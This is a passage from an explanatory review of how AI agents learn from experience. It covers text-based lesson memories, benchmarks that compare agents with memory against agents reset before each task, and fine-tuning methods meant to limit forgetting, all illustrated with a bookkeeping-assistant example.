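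ACE also reflects Zhang and colleagues' view that language models do better with long, detailed material from which they can pick out what matters, while people benefit from concise generalisations. They warn of brevity bias, the tendency of automatic prompt-writing methods to settle on short, generic advice. In one case they cite, such a method kept producing instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which a competent programmer would already know to do. But they accept that some tasks need little detail, such as a simple number game that may require only one reusable rule.

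### Strategies from successes and failures

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, came closer to the opposite view. Their system stores general strategies, and it learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones:

1. After each task, a model reads the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. It is the same model that did the work, and it does not see the correct answer.
2. If it judges the attempt a success, it writes down why the approach worked. If it judges it a failure, it writes down what to avoid.
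3. Each attempt produces at most three entries, with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The software adds them to the store.
4. For the next task, the software finds the most similar past task and puts its entries into the prompt. The agent must say whether each entry is relevant before it acts.

In one task, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. With ReasoningBank, the agent recalled advice to look through the full history and found the right date.

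Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 684 tasks from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. Their figures also include an implementation of Agent Workflow Memory:

| Model | No memory | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of software bugs that Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed in a standard test from 54.0% to 57.4%. These gains are smaller than ACE's, but the agent had no practice period and no correct answers to learn from. In one analysis, the agent used only about 4% more tokens per task with ReasoningBank than without memory, because it finished in fewer steps.

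An agent can also learn more from each task by attempting it several times and comparing the attempts. A strategy that appears in the successful attempts but not in the failed ones is more likely to have caused the success. With five attempts per task, ReasoningBank's score with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.8% to 51.8%. On the shopping tasks, choosing the best of five attempts added 3.2 points without memory and 5.4 points with it. But five attempts cost far more than one, and some tasks, such as paying a firm's invoices, can't be repeated to see what works.

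### Training a model to write and use memory

All of these systems rely on instructions to get useful notes from a model whose weights stay fixed. The alternative is to train the model to take notes. Ouyang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues that applies reinforcement learning to memory management.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes an untested training loop that would reward an agent's notes according to its scores on later tasks. A rough calculation using the essay's proportions of identical and similar tasks shows why most later tasks should resemble the first without being identical to it. Suppose the agent could store either the answer to the headphones question or the rule about cents. The answer adds 100 points if the identical question returns, which happens 1% of the time, so it is worth 1 point on average. If the rule adds 20 points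 on similar questions, which come up 89% of the time, it is worth nearly 18. Training would therefore favour the rule, but it would favour memorising answers if most later tasks were identical.

The essay accepts that storing a whole solution is sometimes sensible, for instance when an agent repeatedly sets up the same programming environment. It also warns that penalising long notes might teach the model to write in a dense shorthand that another copy can use but people find hard to read. An accountant would then lose one of the main advantages of keeping lessons in text, which is being able to check what the bookkeeping assistant has learned.

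### Reorganising the store between tasks

An agent that writes a lesson immediately after a task has only that task to generalise from. If it returns to its records later, it can compare many tasks. This resembles the sleep stage Karpathy proposed, except that the result stays in text.

ACE does a simple version of this before deployment by going over the same training tasks up to five times. The repeated passes raised its average AppWorld score from 56.8% to 59.4%. Starting the test with a playbook from earlier practice, instead of an empty one, raised the score by a similar amount, from 56.1% to 59.5%.

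*MAGNET* (2026), which concerns agents that operate apps through their screens, reorganises its records more thoroughly. The software computes an embedding for each past instruction and links instructions that are similar enough. A model then turns the common pattern in each cluster of tasks into an abstract workflow. This is meant to cope with what the paper calls workflow drift, where an app update makes stored steps obsolete.

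In the database example, an agent that reviewed all its questions about prices might replace "divide electronics prices by 100" with "check the unit of a price column before calculating". The broader lesson would still apply after the migration, but following it would use one of the 15 queries for each question, or about 7% of the available score. Whether the broader lesson is better therefore depends on how often the database changes.

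### How lesson memories fail

#### An unreliable judge

If the system mistakes a failure for a success, it will store bad advice as good. Shinn and colleagues saw a related problem when their agents wrote their own tests for code. On one programming benchmark, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and reflection raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On another, 16.3% were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the agent submitted faulty programs that had passed its tests.

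Reflection lowered GPT-4's score when the tests were removed. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, the model solved 60% without help, 68% with tests and reflection, and 52% with reflection alone. Without tests, it could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and introduced errors.

ACE's results on financial documents show the same dependence on feedback. One task is to label items in company reports with one of 139 categories, and the other is to calculate answers using financial formulas. The table shows scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 when it learned during the test:

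| Method | Labelling | Formulas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with correct answers | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without them | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, without them | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Without correct answers, both systems made the model worse at labelling. A wrong label does not cause an error message, so the model had little to learn from except its own assessment of its labels. Bookkeeping has the same problem, because the software will accept an insurance premium entered in the wrong month, and the accountant may be the only reliable judge of whether the entry is right.

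The evidence from ReasoningBank is more encouraging. Its judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, yet the system still improved. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% by flipping correct verdicts at random, the success rate hardly changed. However, random errors on different tasks may partly cancel out, whereas a real judge is likely to repeat the same kind of error. For example, a model that wrongly treats electronics prices as dollars will approve every answer that makes this mistake.

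The most reliable remedy is feedback from outside the model, such as running the code or asking a person. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest using stronger verifiers and combining several judgements. These would help least when all the judges are wrong in the same way.

#### Wrong lessons that persist

Even with a good judge, a bad lesson can stay in memory. ReasoningBank adds new entries and never deletes old ones, so after the database migration the store could contain both "divide by 100" and "do not divide by 100". Ouyang and colleagues kept this step simple to isolate the effect of what they stored, and left merging and forgetting to future work.

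Zhang and colleagues tested how harmful lessons affect ACE by instructing the Reflector to produce them at regular intervals. On the labelling task, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook and 78.3% with a normal one. With one harmful lesson in every five updates, it still scored 76.1%. When every update was harmful, it scored 66.7%. A playbook can therefore still help when some of its lessons are harmful, if most are sound.

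However, this test doesn't cover the migrated database. The old lesson was correct when the agent wrote it and may have a long record of success. If it has been marked helpful 30 times and harmful twice, a system that looks only at the totals will keep it. Giving recent results more weight would be a simple improvement. Zhang and colleagues propose checking for contradictions and periodically removing outdated entries, but they did not test what happens when the rules change partway through.

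#### Lessons at the wrong level of detail

A lesson can be too narrow to help with the next task or so broad that it does harm. The evidence on narrow lessons comes mostly from the 29 WebArena tasks that involve more than one website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed three of them without memory, one with stored workflows and four with ReasoningBank. A fixed procedure for one site probably helps little when the task moves to another. But differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ouyang and colleagues base much of their claim about transfer within WebArena on these tasks.

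The instructions to the model are meant to prevent narrow lessons. For example, when the model compares several attempts, it must not mention specific websites, queries or text. This makes sense for an agent that visits many websites, but it would be a poor rule for an employee. Taken literally, it would exclude the name of the column that stores prices in cents and the accountant's rule about small prepaid costs, since each matters in only one place. Much of what people learn in a job is local in this way, and a general strategy such as "check the units" can't replace it.

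Broad lessons cause the opposite problem. "Prices are in cents" would give the right result for the headphones but the wrong one for the books. *RIZZ* (2026) deals with this by keeping separate playbooks for individual branches of work, for families of related tasks and for everything the agent does. A rule moves to a broader playbook only if evidence from several branches supports it. The system must then decide which playbooks apply to a new task, and it can get that wrong too.

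#### Imitating stored mistakes

Models tend to copy what is in their context, including mistakes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the success rate with stored workflows fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues added failed attempts to the material the workflows were drawn from. A method designed to extract routines from successful attempts will also extract them from failed ones, and the agent then follows those routines.

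ReasoningBank avoids this by using different instructions for failures, so that the entry is a warning rather than a procedure. Including failed attempts then raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, or six more tasks out of 187. Voyager stores only programs that have passed its check, which is safer but discards any lessons from failures. It also relies on the check being accurate. Wang and colleagues report that the checking model sometimes failed to recognise success, for instance by not treating spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Such an error only loses a good program, but approving a faulty one would be worse because later programs might build on it.

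#### Growth of the store

ReasoningBank worked best when the agent saw very little of what it had stored. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks, the results were:

| Past tasks whose lessons the agent saw | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

The additional lessons came from less similar tasks, and some may have conflicted with the best match. This result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that models benefit from long, detailed playbooks. But their system, ACE, removes duplicates and builds its playbook for one group of apps or one kind of document, while ReasoningBank adds unedited entries from other tasks. A long context may do less harm when its contents are consistent and relevant.

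ACE's playbook more than doubled the number of input tokens per task during testing on AppWorld. Prompt caching offset most of the extra expense, since OpenAI's service supplied 92% of the input from its cache.

It is also uncertain how well ACE controls growth in practice. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which used the published code for a comparison, reports that ACE only adds entries and does not prune or combine them effectively. The playbook had to be capped at 100 entries to keep it from getting too long. A cap is crude, because the system must still choose which entries to keep, but it avoids the sudden collapse that a full rewrite can cause.

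### How far to trust the reported gains

Nearly all of these figures come from researchers who chose the benchmarks and ran both their own design and the competing ones. This can affect the comparison even when the researchers are honest. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, gave every system the same method of searching the store and adding to it, so that only the content of the entries differed. That is a fair way to study content, but they therefore did not test Agent Workflow Memory exactly as its designers built it. Dynamic Cheatsheet's results also varied with the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average AppWorld score by 9.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 1.5.

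The comparisons between an agent with memory and the same agent without it are more trustworthy, because they measure the gain directly. They show that lessons stored as text can improve later work, sometimes by a large amount, without changing the model's weights. But the benchmarks are short and their rules don't change, so they provide little evidence about whether lessons last for months or whether an agent can revise them. Asawa and colleagues, who did not help design ACE, included it in their test with changing rules. It ranked tenth by gain and cost more than any other system, at $62.80 per run.

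## Tests of whether agents improve over a sequence of tasks

Most benchmarks cannot show whether an agent improves with practice. Testers reset the agent before every problem, so it cannot use what it learned from earlier ones. They then average the scores, and the average would be the same whatever the order of the problems.

To test whether an agent learns across tasks, the tasks have to share something that the model did not already pick up in training, and the agent needs feedback from which to work it out. Running problems in a row without resetting the agent would not be enough. Asawa (2026), in the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems have too little in common for one to help with the next.

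### Gain over a fresh start

Scores that rise over such a sequence are still not proof of learning, since the later tasks may be easier. A high total is not proof either, since a strong model may score well on every task without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore measure each system's gain, running it through the sequence once stateful and once stateless. For task t,

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

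where r is the reward, or score. On the tenth task, the gain shows how much the first nine helped. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

Rewards come in different units, such as poker winnings and forecasting accuracy, so raw gains cannot be averaged across kinds of task. The normalised gain divides by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful average − stateless average) / (maximum − stateless average)

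Suppose the bookkeeping assistant averages 0.40 out of 1.0 when it is reset each time and 0.55 when it keeps its experience. Its gain of 0.15 is 25% of the possible 0.60. An assistant that went from 0.80 to 0.95 would also gain 0.15, but that would be 75% of the possible 0.20.

A system can also have a high gain because it started badly. On one of Asawa and colleagues' six tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest reward of all twelve systems but the highest gain, because it did even worse without its notes. They therefore also report reward and cost. When they combine rewards across tasks, they measure every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4's stateless score.

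### Six tasks with something to discover

Their test, Continual Learning Bench, came out in June 2026. It has 301 individual problems in six sequences, each built around something that a system can discover only from experience:

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent could learn | What changes along the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including silent ones | More channels start to appear after scans 30 and 60 |
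| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the code is and how to run its tests | A second project replaces the first after nine bugs |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival from an invented disease | Every four datasets, a new study with its own variable names |
| Database questions | 40 questions | The layout and quirks of the data | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | Four changes of opponent, two of them to an earlier one |
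| Sales forecasting | 12 forecasts | Growth rates for products and cities | A different store's data each year, and new irrelevant columns |

In spectrum monitoring, for example, the seventh scan might show two transmitters, while a third that appeared in two of the first six scans is now silent. Only a system that retains information from the earlier scans can report the third transmitter as present but inactive.

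Two or three experts in the relevant field judged whether each task was realistic and whether experience should help. Asawa and colleagues then ran each system five times on each task, usually changing the order of the problems within each phase, but they generally ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex only once because of the cost.

### Whether plain context beats memory systems

In the paper's headline result, the best system had no special memory at all. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window. The public leaderboard, as it stood on 25 November 2026, gives slightly different figures. All the scores here are percentages of the available room:

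| System | Model | Gain, June | Gain, November | Reward, November | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 19.6 | $30.43 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 18.5 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 13.2 | $31.53 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18.39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 14.8 | $18.34 |
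| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | $14.28 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 5.7 | $27.21 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 6.6 | $62.75 |

Full context had the highest reward with both models, so none of the memory systems beat keeping everything on sequences this short. The headline claim about gain is too strong, however. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 tied with full context on gain in June and was ahead in November. Claude Code, which compacts its history as it grows, matched full context on gain in November. Mem0 can have a higher gain but a lower reward because it started lower. In sales forecasting, for example, GPT-5.4 scored a total of 4.75 with Mem0 when reset each time, against 5.60 with the plain set-up.

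The notepad's deficit with Sonnet also depends heavily on one game, poker. With the notepad, the model finished about 202 big blinds (the larger forced bet) worse over 120 hands than when it played each hand afresh. Going by the results for each task, poker accounts for about 4.6 of the 7.2 points by which the notepad trails full context. Notes about an opponent may do harm once the opponent changes. In sales forecasting, though, the notepad had the best result of any system.

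The choice of model also matters. In the June figures, the gain from the notepad was more than twice as large with Sonnet 4.6 as with GPT-5.4. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models in three harnesses, with either the harness's own memory or an added system such as Mem0, and found that models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory. A ranking of memory systems on one model may therefore not hold on another.

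#### What the best system learned

The 25.4% average combines very different results across tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with full context used about 71% of the available room in sales forecasting; 23% to 25% in database questions, spectrum monitoring and software repair; 7% in patient survival; and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting contributed nearly half of the total.

Much of that gain probably comes from having more data. The agent receives only one store's sales for the past year, and the firm in the scenario discards older records. A stateful agent can save the records it receives and fit its forecast to several years of sales from several stores, while a stateless agent has only one year from one store. A good employee would also keep the records, but this is a simpler ability than learning how an opponent plays.

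Agents improved least on the two tasks where learning was hardest, patient survival and poker. In the patient-survival task, the agent gets no scores between datasets and has to learn by comparing studies that use different names for the same traits. In poker, the cards affect each result, so the agent has to separate luck from the opponent's habits. Feedback is also missing or noisy in a lot of real work.

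#### Whether the baselines are fair

The leaderboard's table for spectrum monitoring raises a doubt about the gain figures. Subtracting gain from reward gives a stateless score of about 19.76 for all twelve systems, as if Asawa and colleagues had used one shared baseline. In their paper's figures for the other five tasks, the baselines differ between systems. In the database task, they range from about 3.5 for Codex to 8.2 for Claude Code. Using each system's own baseline also reproduces the reported overall gains, such as 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6 with full context.

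In spectrum monitoring, each scan lists the signals it detected, and a system with no memory can do little more than copy the list. The identical scores probably result from this rather than from an error.

Noise in the baselines is a more serious problem. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful system five times but each baseline only once, and their error ranges for individual tasks cover only the stateful runs. In the patient-survival task, GPT-5.4 without experience scored 0.38 in ACE's set-up and 1.38 in the notepad's. Nobody can tell from one run whether the set-up or chance caused the difference. The high baseline made the notepad look harmful on that task, with a gain of minus 48% of the available room for improvement, and lowered its overall gain by eight points. The notepad's overall gain with GPT-5.4 also doubled between June and November while its listed cost stayed the same, which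 makes small differences in rank hard to trust.

The maximum scores are also partly out of reach. In spectrum monitoring, even a perfect learner would score below 100%, because the agent is marked against all 13 channels from the first scan, when most of the narrow ones have not yet transmitted. A human baseline would show how much of the gap to the maximum a capable person could close, but the leaderboard did not have one in November. Snorkel AI, the data company that helped to build the benchmark, said it was working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

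#### What the test leaves open

The newest model on the November leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well the models released in the second half of the year learn from experience.

It does not yet include any system that updates its weights either. It compares only ways of keeping experience outside the model, so it cannot show whether weight updates would do better. The sequences are short enough that a system that keeps the full context seldom has to discard anything, and Asawa acknowledges that they may not have exposed the limits of that approach. He plans longer sequences because people go on to hundreds or thousands of tasks. *MetaClaw* (2026) introduces a benchmark closer to that scale, with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays and rules that change with the user's feedback.

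### Holding on to early beliefs

Agents often kept early wrong beliefs despite feedback, and the database migration creates several opportunities for this mistake. It adds a column with updated electronics prices but keeps the old column. It also replaces one table but leaves an incomplete copy of it in the database. An agent that uses the old price column gets a plausible price and no error message. Asawa and colleagues tell the agent that a migration has taken place, but it still has to work out which of its earlier discoveries remain true.

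Agents also made the opposite mistake and abandoned useful beliefs too quickly. In sales forecasting, one agent received an overall score of 0.945 for a forecast with 75 entries. It decided it had overestimated several products in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 230 king-size bed frames a year. When the next score was 0.936, it decided it had underestimated them, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 in five years. The agent could learn almost nothing about bed frames from a single score for 75 entries, but it treated each score as a clear reason to change its forecast and never settled on a figure in between.

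A third agent had useful notes but did not apply them. By the fifteenth dataset in the patient-survival task, it had seen studies that measured traits such as family history and cognitive ability. The new dataset lacked those traits, so the agent needed the earlier evidence to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups. It concluded that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates, which earned almost no reward. These single cases illustrate how agents fail but don't show how often they do.

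Asawa and colleagues divided the gain into two parts to separate the two kinds of failure. Gain on the first problem after each change reflects stability, since the agent has only older experience to use. Gain on the remaining problems reflects plasticity, since the agent has had feedback on the new conditions. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well. Full context and Claude Code adapted quickest. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so most of their gain came from practice under the current conditions.

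Asawa guesses that writing a belief down may make it harder to change, because the model becomes confident in its own notes. He says how to design such harnesses better is an open question. If he is right, the bookkeeping assistant might handle April's new rule on small costs better with the accountant's original messages than with a note it wrote in January.

### Faster starts, similar results

In a November 2026 test with newer models, experience helped agents get started but did little for the quality of the finished work. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents short machine-learning projects, such as forecasting electricity data or finding the equation behind a set of measurements. Each sequence had three to five related projects of 30 minutes each. The stateful agent kept its conversation, files and code throughout the sequence,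 while the stateless one started each project with an empty workspace.

Besides the final result, the test measured how early the agent found good solutions, by averaging its best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. Suppose a stateful and a stateless agent each score 0 until they find a solution worth 0.8, and never improve on it. If the stateful agent takes 3 minutes and the stateless agent takes 12, their averages are 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 18/30 = 0.48. The stateful agent's gain from speed is then 24 points out of 100, although both finish with the same result.

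| Agent's model | Final score when reset | Gain in final score | Gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience. The stateful agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by 1.2 points at the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results, and a few projects account for much of that improvement, since its median gain was 1.3 points.

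The advantage of keeping experience came from the first attempt. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 produced a working solution about nine minutes earlier when they kept their experience, and most agents' first solutions were also somewhat better. Once Qin and colleagues discounted both effects, no agent still had an advantage, so experience had not made the agents better at improving a solution. This fits the result for the Minecraft agent Voyager, whose library of programs mainly saved it time.

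Saving time is still valuable, since a bookkeeper who knows the firm's files can process more invoices in a day. There were also signs that experience accumulates. On the projects built from artificial data, the lead over the reset agent was larger on later projects than on the first for every model except Sonnet 4.6. But three to five projects is a very small number, and because of the cost, Qin and colleagues repeated the main comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol.

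#### Relevant and irrelevant lessons

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Every agent started each project afresh and could receive only written cards summarising earlier experiments. The cards included the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which it might fail. Some agents received cards from related projects, some from an unrelated sequence, and some received none.

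Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four models, by 2.6 to 5.9 points over irrelevant ones, but those three then took longer to find good solutions. With relevant cards, the fourth model, Sonnet 4.6, had a worse first solution but progressed much faster. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, irrelevant cards improved the final results about as much as relevant ones.

That last result makes it harder to interpret gain as evidence that an agent has learned about its job. Cards from an unrelated project might help because they contain general advice, such as testing a simple model first, or because they prompt the agent to plan. These effects can't be separated from knowledge of the task by comparing agents with and without memory, so a good test also needs an agent given irrelevant cards. However, the experiment covered only one sequence of tasks, and some of the differences may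 be due to chance.

Relevant lessons could also do harm. Sonnet 4.6 stayed with a weaker type of forecasting model because of very specific cards, and other agents applied an earlier lesson where it no longer held.

### Tests without a reset baseline

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, has more realistic tasks but provides weaker evidence of learning. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments for 89 job roles. Each series has five levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. Later levels build on tools, data, preferences and rules from earlier ones. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the series.

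These scores look like a failure to sustain learning, but an agent that learned nothing could produce similar ones. Suppose it passes any level it reaches 76% of the time. It would then pass

(0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵) / 5 ≈ 47%

of all the levels and complete about 25% of the series, simply because one failure ends the series. The completion rate therefore does not show whether the agent was getting better, worse or neither. It would take a stateless run on the same levels to find out.

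The exam does measure the effect of feedback. The median system's pass rate across the levels was 5.3 percentage points higher when agents could revise a failed submission once after being told what was wrong. This is mainly evidence that agents can correct work they have just done, as the household agents in *Reflexion* could.

*MemoryBench* is also close to everyday use, and it found current systems poor at learning from users' feedback. But Asawa and colleagues group it with tests of recall over long conversations, because a system does not have to discover hidden regularities and use them on later problems. The accountant's correction is somewhere between recall and this kind of discovery. She states the rule, so the assistant does not have to discover it, but it does have to recognise where else the rule applies.

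According to Qin and colleagues, AgentCL (Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning to test both memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned from earlier tasks. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in a physical setting. An agent practises two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that combines them. Testers compare its success with that of an agent that goes straight to the hard task, to see whether the practice helped.

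### Whether newer models gain more

The results from early 2026 may understate what memory can now do if models are becoming better at using notes. Anthropic offered some evidence that they are when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had the model play the deck-building card game *Slay the Spire* with and without files for notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

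Comparing gains is the right kind of measure, but Anthropic gave only the ratio, so Fable 5 could have gained 3 points from the files to Opus 4.8's 1, or 60 to its 20. The announcement omits the number of games played, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has no section on the game. Anthropic was also promoting the new model, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Independent tests suggest the opposite. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had the best scores when reset, and experience did not improve their final results. In Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with full context, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%. One likely reason is that a strong model can often work out in 30 minutes what a weaker one has to learn from experience. Strong models may have more to learn from a long card game full of unfamiliar combinations, or from a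 firm's private habits, which no model can work out in advance.

### Learning inside an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an agent learns skills within an environment it has not seen before. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so whatever the agent learns must be kept in its context or in data the harness saves. High scores are therefore evidence that a model can learn new rules this way. Critics of the idea that these features can replace continual learning doubt that this works for anything truly new.

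In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The Foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other companies' models. Because the model was the same in both runs, the 37-point gain came from the change of harness. Some of what looked like a limit on the model's ability to learn was therefore due to how the standard harness handled the model's experience.

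ARC-AGI-3 does not measure how long such learning lasts or how well it transfers. What an agent learns in one environment does not have to help it in another, and the rules, unlike those in the migrated database, do not change after the agent has mastered them. An agent could therefore score 100% without being able to carry what it learns from one job to the next.

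## Experiments that update the weights after training

Training a lesson into the weights would make it last beyond the session. It might also build skills that can't be conveyed in a note, which matters most to critics of substitution. But it could damage the model's other abilities, and it adds the cost of training and serving a separate version of the model. Researchers have tried to reduce these drawbacks in many ways, ranging from minor modifications of ordinary fine-tuning to models whose weights keep changing as they run.

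### Fine-tuning that does less damage

To measure forgetting, researchers usually test a model on unrelated questions before and after training, and work out what share of the score it lost:

forgetting = (score before − score after) / score before

If the bookkeeping assistant answered 80 of 100 payroll questions correctly before it trained on prepaid costs and 60 afterwards, it forgot 25%. Backward transfer measures changes in performance only on lessons learned during the training sequence. A model could keep every new bookkeeping rule and still get worse at arithmetic, which backward transfer would not measure.

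#### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, attribute forgetting to all tasks sharing the same weights. They used a model in which a memory layer, a large table of trainable entries, replaces one of the ordinary layers. Each entry, or slot, has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are weights, so they persist after the session ends. The table had a million slots, and each token looked up 32 of them in each of four parallel searches.

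Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused forgetting, because some slots do general work, such as helping with grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that the new fact used a lot and other text seldom used:

1. The model reads a batch of paraphrases of one fact, and the software counts how often it looks up each slot.
2. The software checks how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary training text also used that slot.
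3. It scores the slots, updates the values of the top 500 and freezes everything else.

The score is borrowed from document search, where it picks out words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere:

score = share of lookups in this batch × ln(1,001 / (ordinary batches using the slot + 1))

Suppose one slot receives 1% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1), which is zero. A second slot receives 0.2% of the lookups but appears in only nine ordinary batches. Its score is 0.002 × ln(100.1), or about 0.009, so the second slot changes and the first does not.

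In the main test, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse updates. It learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse updates as with the other two methods. Results were similar when it learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles. Some of the advantage came from a simpler optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), which helped the sparse method but not the others. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

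One limitation was that the model needed its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and also reports minimal forgetting. In the same experiments, full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on how the weights are changed, but it doesn't show that the weights are the best place to store trivia. At about 30 tokens each, all 1,000 facts would fit in 30,000 tokens, a small part of a current context window, and Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with putting the facts in context. The update also takes up about a megabyte (500 slots of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes per number), while the accountant's correction is about a hundred bytes of text.

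#### Reinforcement learning

Another approach changes what the model trains on and keeps its design the same. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Online reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just produced, while ordinary fine-tuning uses answers from another source, which may be very different from what the model would write.

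Suppose that before training, the assistant books a premium correctly in its usual format 20% of the time, correctly in the accountant's unusual format 1% of the time, and wrongly 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on the accountant's own entries would push the unusual format towards 100%. Reinforcement learning would reward a correct entry in either format. If it moved the probability of wrong answers to the correct ones in their existing proportions, the usual format would rise to about 95% and the unusual one to about 5%.

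Both versions now get every premium right, but fine-tuning has moved the model further. A standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

It is 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 4.6 for fine-tuning. A smaller change in what the model writes usually requires a smaller change to the weights and so puts fewer other abilities at risk.

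The method has two drawbacks for learning on the job. It has no success to reward if the model never books a premium correctly, and it needs someone to score many attempts, whereas the accountant explains the right answer once.

#### Self-distillation

Self-distillation tries to combine the two, learning from an explanation while training on the model's own answers. This is the approach of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a demonstration in its context window. The student is the same model without it. Training goes roughly like this:

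1. The student answers a question.
2. The teacher reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for each token.
3. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the student gives the word "expense" a probability of 80% at the start of an entry, and the teacher, which has access to the accountant's correction, gives it 10%. Training makes the student less likely to start with "expense". The student gets such guidance at every token, whereas reinforcement learning might give it one score for the whole answer.

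Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Need Sleep* that the method reduces catastrophic forgetting compared with standard fine-tuning. They were proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to overstate this one's benefits.

Self-distillation depends on in-context learning, because it trains into the weights what the model has learned from context. If the assistant can't apply the correction to an insurance premium when the correction is in its context, the teacher's outputs contain nothing useful to train on.

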